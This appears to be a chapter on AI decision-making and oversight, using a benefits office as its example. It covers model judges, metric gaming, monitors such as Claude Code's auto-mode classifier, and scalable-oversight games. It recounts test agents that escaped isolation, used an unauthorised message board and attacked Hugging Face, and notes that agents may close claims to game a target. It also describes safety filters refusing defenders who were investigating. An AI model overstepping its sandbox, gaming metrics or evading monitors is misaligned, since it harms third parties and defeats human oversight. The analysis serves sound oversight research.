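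Some models do very well when the law gives a clear answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decision, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. They later asked GPT-5 which state's law should apply to a car accident, a question 61 federal judges had answered in an earlier study. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the later study, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but five other models ranged from 50% to 92%.

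Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. In their first study, as quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. This may be true of the war crimes case. It explains the 52% less well, because neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic side in the accident study, and the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions that some of the judges made factual or legal errors. The percentage doesn't show which departures from the rule were wise and which were mistakes.

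Criminal sentencing leaves much more room for judgement. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 128 criminal cases that courts had already decided. For each case, lawyers wrote down the court's judgment and two bad alternatives. One applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other rested on grounds that the law or the evidence didn't support. Four commercial models came closest to the court's judgment in 84% to 94% of cases, and three open models in 34% to 66%. The commercial models missed 53 times between them, and in 39 of those misses they came closest to the alternative that ignored the circumstances.

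These results are impressive, but one looks too good. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the same sentence as the court in 85% of cases, which is probably more than a second human judge would manage. The courts' recordings were public, so the model may have recognised some cases even though the researchers had changed the names. Even if it didn't, a court had been able to resolve every case, so the set is only a mild test of how models handle something new.

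Another weakness is that, in close cases, a model judge's decision can depend on which advocate argues better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Ireland on which the human judges had split. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so it would have won about half the time if the judge had ignored the quality of the arguments. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest won between 63% and over 90% of the time against the weakest.

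A judge should respond to good arguments, so 50% isn't the ideal. Nobody knows how human judges would have scored. A low score can also be a bad sign, because a judge that guesses isn't swayed by arguments either. But in a benefits office, claimants often argue their own cases. If two people in the same position send in claims and only one writes well, the decisions shouldn't differ much.

Tests of general legal skill give mixed results as well. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026) reports that 16 contracts professors preferred language models' answers to their colleagues' in about 75% of blind comparisons, with a similar advantage on hypothetical cases. Those were short answers to the kind of question students ask. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body and averaged 72% on factual correctness but under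 40% on legal reasoning. These models are already old for this field, and newer ones might do much better.

It is also unclear whose standard a model should match. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares chatbots' views of what is legally "reasonable" with people's. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), law professor Christopher Buccafusco and his colleagues at Duke University found that the chatbots did well in some areas and showed worrying trends in others. Legal scholars have argued for decades that ideas of reasonableness vary between demographic groups. If they are right, a perfectly consistent model would apply some people's idea of what is reasonable to everybody.

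### When the measure becomes the target

An objective can also be clear enough for everyone to apply and still produce bad results. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually state it more simply as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

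Suppose that out of every 1,000 claims, 800 are easy and take 5 days each. The other 200 are hard, perhaps because the claimant has irregular earnings or missing papers, and take 40 days each. The average is

(800 × 5 + 200 × 40) / 1,000 = 12 days.

The office refuses 40 of the easy claims and 60 of the hard ones. We assume for simplicity that all these refusals are correct. The office then receives an order to cut the average to 8 days.

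The office could hire staff or improve its forms. It could also pick 103 hard claims at random and refuse them on the first day for lack of evidence. The average then falls to (800 × 5 + 103 × 1 + 97 × 40) / 1,000, which is just under 8 days. But 70% of people with hard claims are entitled to the money, so the office would wrongly refuse about 72 of the 103.

The assembly's 2% limit is meant to stop this, and it would, because a second review would overturn 42% of the refusals. But the office could "close" the same 103 claims as incomplete and invite the claimants to apply again. A closed claim isn't a refusal, so it never reaches the second review.

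| Per 1,000 claims | Before the target | Refusing hard claims at once | Closing them as incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 12 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Recorded refusals | 100 | 172 | 69 |
| Refusals that a second review would overturn | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Entitled people turned away | 0 | 72 | 72 |

With closures, every official figure improves. The automatic halt at a 12% refusal rate would catch the first trick, where the rate is 17%, but not the second, where it drops to 7%.

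If the office trains or adjusts its agents to lower *T*, and closing claims early lowers *T*, the agents may start closing claims early without anyone intending it. The office could limit closures, but it would then have to anticipate other loopholes too.

Officials respond to targets in the same way algorithms do. In 2014, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that a hospital in Phoenix had left about 1,700 veterans off its official waiting list. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first appointment, but veterans in the inspector general's sample had waited an average of 115 days. Goodhart's law is therefore an argument against relying on a few numbers, whether people or algorithms do the work.

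The two cases differ in how people find out. Staff in Phoenix knew what was happening, and a doctor who had worked there reported it. When software closes the claims, perhaps nobody knows, but software usually leaves better records than a secret paper list does. If the office told an auditor to compare the closed claims with the hard ones, the auditor would see the pattern in an afternoon.

### Calculation and judgement

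Joseph Weizenbaum's argument would apply even if models agreed with good judges every time. Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he separated deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, deciding is a computation that somebody can program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which includes non-mathematical factors such as emotion.

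Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in *Judging Computation*). He thought they might even reach correct decisions, but on grounds that no human being should accept. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) develops a similar argument. Even if a system accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. A score of 94% for matching the courts can't resolve this objection, which concerns how the system arrived at the result.

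How much that matters seems to depend on the decision. If the office returns a claim because a payslip is missing, it hardly matters to the claimant whether a person or a program noticed. The woman with her former husband on the sofa has more reason to want somebody who knows what it is like to look after a sick person. Weizenbaum's argument fits her case well, but it gives no way to tell her case from the payslip case, so it could rule out nearly everything or almost nothing.

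Human judges' reasons are also hard to inspect. In a lecture reported by the Chicago law school, Posner describes a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they make them. He doubts that AI models can reliably explain their decisions either. For a case that could go either way, he still prefers a person: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." That seems sensible, since people can question, outvote or replace a judge. To act on this preference, the office has to know which of its cases those are.

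### The hard-case test

The office can find out before it switches the agents on. It asks the people who set the objective to decide a sample of hard cases and checks whether they agree. If they can't agree on what their own objective requires, the agents have nothing definite to carry out. For the benefits office, the test could go like this:

1. Staff and claimants' advisers collect 60 hard cases from past appeals and from their own experience. They can also run old claims through several language models, much as He and colleagues did with conversations, and pick some on which the models split.
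2. Nine people who took part in setting the objective, from both the assembly and the legislature, decide each case alone. They use only the written objective and the law, and they give a reason each time. The specialists who drafted the formula don't take part, because they know what they meant by it.
3. The nine compare their answers, discuss the cases on which they split, and amend the objective if they can agree on an amendment.
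4. They repeat the exercise with new cases, since they will remember the old ones.
5. The office runs the agents on the cases and compares the results.

Some agreement is just luck. Two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all yes-or-no cases. A common correction is

*κ* = (*p*(observed) − *p*(chance)) / (1 − *p*(chance)).

If pairs of participants agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, *κ* is 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to full agreement. The reasons they give are at least as useful as *κ*. One participant may have misread a date, which is easy to correct, while another may think that nursing a sick ex-husband makes two people a couple again.

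| The nine people | The agents | What the office can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Reach the same result | Let agents decide such claims |
| Agree | Reach a different result | Correct the agents, or leave such claims to staff |
| Agree only after discussion | Not tested yet | Add the agreed point to the objective and test it on new cases |
| Still disagree | Any result | Send such claims to staff, or ask the legislature to settle the point |

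The test also gives a rough estimate of how much work will stay with people. Suppose the nine still disagree on 15 of the 60 cases. The office receives 20,000 claims a day, of which 4,000 are hard. If the sample is typical of these, about 1,000 a day would need a person. At half an hour each, they would take about 83 people working six hours a day. That is expensive but possible, provided the office can recognise these claims when they arrive.

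Even if all nine agree on all 60 cases, they might still split on up to about 5% of hard cases, or 200 claims a day (statisticians estimate this percentage as 3 divided by the sample size). They might also agree because they are alike, so several of the nine should be people who have claimed benefits. The people who tune the agents shouldn't see the cases beforehand, or they will end up tuning the agents to the test as well.

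The test can only include cases that somebody has met or imagined. Hart argued that others will turn up, so the office should repeat the test every year with cases from recent appeals and complaints. The second year's sample would include the woman who can't safely send a bank statement if somebody had read her complaint.

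## Building algorithms that supervise other algorithms

The benefits office learns little about what its agents do on an ordinary day from a yearly test on 60 hard cases. If each of their 20,000 daily claims takes 50 actions, such as opening a record, asking for a payslip or sending a letter, the agents take a million actions a day, far more than staff could look at. The office will therefore want software to watch the agents.

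In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, proposed "AI guardians", a second layer of AI systems that would check whether working systems still follow the law and their programmers' guidelines, and correct them if they don't. They thought people couldn't do this alone because AI systems keep learning after their release, are often too complicated to inspect, and make many choices without asking anyone. One kind of guardian, on board a self-driving car, would make sure the car didn't learn to speed by copying other drivers. Another would audit the treatment advice that software gives doctors in intensive care.

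The Etzionis think a guardian needn't be more intelligent than the system it watches. They compare it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the appliances it protects. The comparison works well for dangers that people can measure, like too much current, and trading halts work on the same principle. But a circuit breaker can't detect a problem that leaves the current normal, such as a toaster burning the bread.

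They also asked who would oversee the supervising algorithms, and answered that people should have the final say and that every system should have an off switch. Wiener's objection applies here, because the operator may not know when to use the switch. The article called for research and reported no tests. Ten years later, AI companies run algorithms that supervise other algorithms and have published some results.

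### Four kinds of supervising algorithm

The simplest kind is a fixed limit. The office could block an agent from paying out more than two months' benefit at once, or from closing a claim before sending two reminders. Anyone can test a limit by trying to exceed it. But a limit covers only what somebody thought to forbid, and people tend to loosen limits that get in their way. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, lets users exempt commands from approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written such exemptions, many of them broad enough to allow almost any command, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

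An anomaly detector raises an alert when activity differs a lot from normal, like the earlier halt on refusals above 12%. The office could also watch how many claims the agents close as incomplete. Suppose they normally close about 400 a day and the detector goes off at 500. If the agents began closing hard claims to meet the speed target, the number would pass 2,000 on the first day, and the detector would catch it even if nobody had foreseen that trick. However, the detector can't establish whether the closures are wrong, since a new law might also cause them, and an extra 50 wrongful closures a day wouldn't set it off.

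A classifier approves or blocks each action an agent proposes before the action takes effect, so it can prevent harm. Many classifiers are now language models, which can handle questions that don't involve numbers, such as whether a claimant's file supports the reason given in a refusal letter. But the office has to pay for a decision on every action, and some of those decisions will be wrong.

An AI reviewer reads a longer stretch of work, sometimes including the agent's written reasoning, and passes doubtful cases to a person. It could detect that an agent has asked one claimant for the same bank statement six times, although each request looks fine by itself. Reviewers usually cost the most to run, and many check actions only after they have been taken. Their mistakes are the hardest to find, because somebody has to reread the same work.

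### Misses and false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of the office's million daily actions are harmful. A monitor that misses 10% of them lets 100 through. If the office adds a second monitor with the same miss rate, the number that gets past both depends on

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the two monitors' mistakes are independent, the second monitor misses 10% of what the first one missed, and 10 harmful actions get through. If it misses 60% of them, 60 get through. Testing each monitor separately would show a 10% miss rate either way. The office can tell which situation it is in only by testing both monitors on the same cases.

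False alarms are the other problem. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless actions, it produces about 10,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take some 830 hours, or about 140 people working six hours a day. Only one alert in 12 would be about a harmful action. If only 10 actions a day were harmful, fewer than one alert in a thousand would be about a harmful action.

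The office can trade misses for false alarms by changing how it combines the monitors.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions let through | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 100 | 10,000 |
| Two independent monitors, either of which can block | 10 | 19,900 |
| The same, but the second misses 60% of what the first missed | 60 | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Two independent monitors that must both object | 190 | 100 |

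The last arrangement makes sense for mistakes that staff can easily correct, such as a letter with the wrong opening hours. If an action would stop somebody's rent money, the office would want either monitor alone to be able to block it, and would have to pay for the extra reviews.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

The most detailed public figures for a system of this kind come from Claude Code, which by default used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in a count it published in August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were clearly willing to refuse when they paid attention.

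Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, in which software makes these decisions. It combines several of the forms above:

1. A fixed list lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file.
2. Edits inside the user's own project also go through, because the user can inspect them later.
3. For everything else, a language model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
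4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic wanted it to judge the actions without being influenced by the agent's stated reasons for them.

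| | False alarms (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real harmful actions) | Misses (1,000 invented attempts to leak data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is blocked only if the model flags it twice, so the second step reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through, as in the last row of the earlier table. At these rates, the benefits office would have about 4,000 false alarms and 170 missed harmful actions a day.

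The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also found these cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the shared record of earlier versions. Deciding whether the request covers that is like deciding whether a rule against vehicles covers a toy car. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no rewording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

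Anthropic then compared the classifier with people. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
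|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These counts, derived from the published totals, also show that the testers would have added little as a second check. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused 6, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and software.

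The experiment is good evidence that the classifier is better than a bored person. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers were working on somebody else's code and faced no consequences for mistakes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more done when the agent doesn't stop to ask. Its data from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and a language model graded the harm.

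In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

An office that buys a second monitor from a different company may not get one that errs independently of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so picking among them at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. On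 the second leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when different companies had built them on different designs. This is a problem for supervision, because an office would naturally choose the two best models it could afford. Part of the effect may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the correct answer and the leaderboard will count both as wrong.

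The 60% in this study and the 60% in the worked example measure different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the *same* wrong answer when both are wrong, while the office needs to know how often the second monitor is wrong when the first one is. Their other results are more relevant to the office's problem. When one model graded the others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the same company.

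They also simulated a job market in which each employer uses a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference. Still, when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, applying to other employers helps less than it would if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

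Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which 15 models answered legal questions and the majority decided. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But in this test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

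At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so blocking an action whenever any one monitor objects could catch errors that the others miss. But if 15 independent monitors each had a false alarm rate of 1%, this rule would produce about 140,000 false alarms a day in the benefits office.

Combining different kinds of check is probably a better way to get independence. A cap on payments and a language model that reads refusal letters have little in common, so there is less reason to expect them to fail on the same cases. None of these studies tested this, so the office would have to measure how often both fail together.

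### Supervising a more capable system

Monitors may also have to watch agents that are more capable than they are. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied it with games between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The guard's expected chance of winning is

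*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*(opponent) − *E*(guard)) / 400)),

where *E* is a player's rating at that particular game. A guard rated 400 points below its opponent would win about one game in 11.

A model's rating at a game isn't the same as its general ability, so the researchers fitted lines relating the two. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed if the opponent's general ability was 400 points above the guard's.

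| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger opponents. The result for debate looks much better than the others, but tossing a coin to choose between the two debaters would do almost as well. It is more encouraging that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. For hidden faults in code, extra ability helped the opponent more than the guard, but mostly because stronger models more often produced code that worked at all. Their working faults were no harder to find.

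One proposed solution is a chain in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises one that is stronger still. This makes each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 59% of the time, because the chances multiply. Engels and colleagues calculate the best number of steps for each game, and their estimates already account for such chains.

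These were games, and the researchers acknowledge their limits. The hidden faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. An AI system that describes an escape in a story might not be able to carry one out. The debaters opposed each other, but real systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The models are also old, so the percentages probably don't apply to current systems.

For the benefits office, the estimates are probably too pessimistic, because its agents would mostly make ordinary mistakes and wouldn't try to hide them. The study is more relevant to the Etzionis' claim that a guardian can be simpler than the system it guards. That claim holds for a cap on payments, but it looks doubtful when the guardian has to interpret what the other system is doing. An office that upgrades its agents should therefore retest its monitors, even if the monitors haven't changed.

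### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a failure of supervision at OpenAI allowed its agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to find security weaknesses and had intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the test involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. These numbers come from an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

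As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, the company missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. The technical report by OpenAI gives the dates:

- **Late May:** An internal team observed an agent using a message board, as well as internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
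- **5 July:** A second alert followed a system failure. Staff took the affected system offline and closed some of the gaps, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** An alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI led to a new investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

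Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company found it with an anomaly detector. Language models sorted through the company's security data, and a combination of signals stood out. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out that Hugging Face had noticed when it asked the company to cancel some login credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

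In terms of the latency formula, OpenAI's *t*(notice) was short and its *t*(decide) was the problem, even though it didn't make the connection until nine days after the break-in began. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and staff investigated it and correctly identified the test as the source. The people who handled the July alert also didn't know how much the agents' messages mattered, although another team had seen such messages in May.

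OpenAI also had AI reviewers that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current version of these reviewers would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible but hard to evaluate, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the reviewers better at finding this kind of behaviour. Even then, an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the test.

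OpenAI now requires AI reviewers on all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is probably the most important change, because staff now need a good reason to let the activity continue. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

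Thirty minutes is still a long time for software. The benefits office's agents would take about 21,000 actions in that time. OpenAI is therefore working on tools that end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

Hugging Face also ran into a false alarm while investigating the attack. It tried to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the first commercial models it tried refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A supervising algorithm that blocks legitimate users during an emergency can do serious harm even if its average false alarm rate is low.

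### What to rely on and what to test from outside

An office can reasonably rely on supervising algorithms where somebody has defined the harm and measured how often the software misses it. Software is also good at repetitive checking. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. This is a good reason for software to do routine checks, but it doesn't settle whether software has the authority to turn a claimant down.

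Anthropic's own error rates for Claude Code's auto mode are a poor basis for deciding how far to rely on it, because they depend heavily on the choice of test cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account, describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Auto mode let through 81% of the harmful actions and blocked 20% of the harmless ones, compared with 17% and 0.4% in Anthropic's own figures. The results don't necessarily conflict, since vague instructions make it harder to establish what the user wanted, and another Claude model did most of the labelling. But an office whose staff give vague instructions should give more weight to the 81% figure.

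Outside testers can also help improve a system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of harmful actions that the classifier had failed to block. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and the classifier caught about half of those it would previously have missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

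Testers should compare results with the monitor on and off. In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to mislead an agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode. The agents resisted nearly all the attempts without the monitor, so the test provides little evidence about how well the monitor works.

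For the benefits office, an outside tester would need to answer at least these questions:

- Which of the agents' activities does no monitor cover?
- How many harmful actions get past all the monitors together?
- Do the error rates hold up on cases that the developer hasn't seen?
- What do staff do when an alert arrives, and how long do they take?

Answering the last question requires a drill, with a realistic alert that staff don't expect. The inquiry by METR and Redwood could not replace such a drill. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes both the decision of 27 June and the alert of 19 July. To judge the supervision as well as the agents, a tester must be free to choose which dates to examine.

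Testers can measure how often monitors miss harmful actions by inserting some of their own in a copy of the system, where nobody gets hurt. About 860 would be enough to estimate a miss rate of 10% to within two percentage points. If testers instead checked approved actions at random, they would have to read about 10,000 to expect to find a single harmful one, which at five minutes each would take over 800 hours. Inserting test cases takes much less work, but it covers only harms that the testers have imagined. So they should also read complaints from claimants and trace each one to the actions that caused it, to see which monitor approved them.

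## Giving people a review they can carry out

By the time a tester traces a complaint to the action that caused it, the claimant may have gone weeks without money. An office could try to prevent this by having a person check each refusal before it takes effect, and laws in many countries now require similar checks. The check helps only if people can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Researchers have tested this ability with risk scores and, more recently, with chatbots.

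### What people do with a risk score

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score predicts how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured how much such a score improves people's predictions. They built one from the records of defendants whom courts had released, so they knew how each case had turned out. Then 554 people recruited online each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk. Only some of them saw the score.

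| Who made the prediction | False alarms |
|---|---|
| People without the score | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 10.1% |

A false alarm is a defendant who was rated high-risk, using a 50% cut-off, but then kept to the terms of release. The score helped participants, but on average they would have done better to copy it. They couldn't tell how accurate the score was on their own 25 cases, and the more confident they were, the less accurate they tended to be. They also raised the predicted risk above the score more often for black defendants (30% of the time) than for white ones (22%). Double counting seems to be part of the reason. Participants raised their predictions for earlier arrests, which the score already included and which were more common among the black defendants.

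In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then tested five ways of presenting a score to 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging loan applicants. Participants predicted best when they had to write down their own estimate before seeing the score. Telling them the true outcome after each case didn't reliably help. None of the five methods enabled them to judge how accurate the score was.

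These were members of the public earning a few dollars, and judges know far more about defendants, but it isn't clear that judges use scores any better. Kentucky has required its judges to consult one since 2011. According to research that Green and Chen cite, the recommendation was immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. The judges may have had good reasons in some of these cases, but a person with the final say can undo a policy as easily as they can correct a machine's mistakes.

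A reviewer's own mistakes matter most when the software is already fairly accurate. Suppose a share *e* of the software's decisions is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

If 2% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, review adds more errors than it removes if the reviewer also overturns more than about 1% of the correct decisions. An office may still want the review, because wrongly refusing somebody rent money is usually worse than wrongly paying it. That office could let reviewers overturn refusals but not approvals.

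### When the adviser is a chatbot

Chatbots may make automation bias worse because they can give a fluent argument along with an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people accept an AI system's answer in place of their own reasoning. Their participants solved problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), one group could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one.

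Human review is a weak safeguard when reviewers reject only about one wrong AI answer in five. Across 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. They did follow correct advice more often than wrong advice, at 92.7% versus 79.8% in one experiment with 359 people, described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

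Motivation helps somewhat. In a third experiment, PsyPost reports, people who received a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback rejected 42% of the faulty advice, up from 20%. The feedback may have mattered more than in Green and Chen's experiment because these problems have definite answers. When a defendant given a 40% risk score turns up in court, that is very little evidence of whether 40% was right. A benefits office is in an even worse position because it may not learn for months, if ever, that a refusal was wrong.

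People can also do worse with AI advice than they would have done alone. In another study, covered in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers deliberately chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised their score with the model to only 16%.

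Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong suggestions. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A real product might be wrong less often, but the study is worrying because these were specialists doing their normal work.

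*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence on the other side. In a trial in real clinics, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests the doctors weren't copying its output. However, the trial measured ordinary use, so it doesn't show how many would have caught a planted error.

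The strength of automation bias also seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong missed more errors. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses had no consistent effect. An office that lets staff approve a refusal with one click but demands a written justification for overturning it should expect staff to overturn few refusals. It could ask for a one-sentence reason in both cases.

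### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer misses an error, the organisation may blame the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the person nearest to an automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails, as Elish wrote in a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

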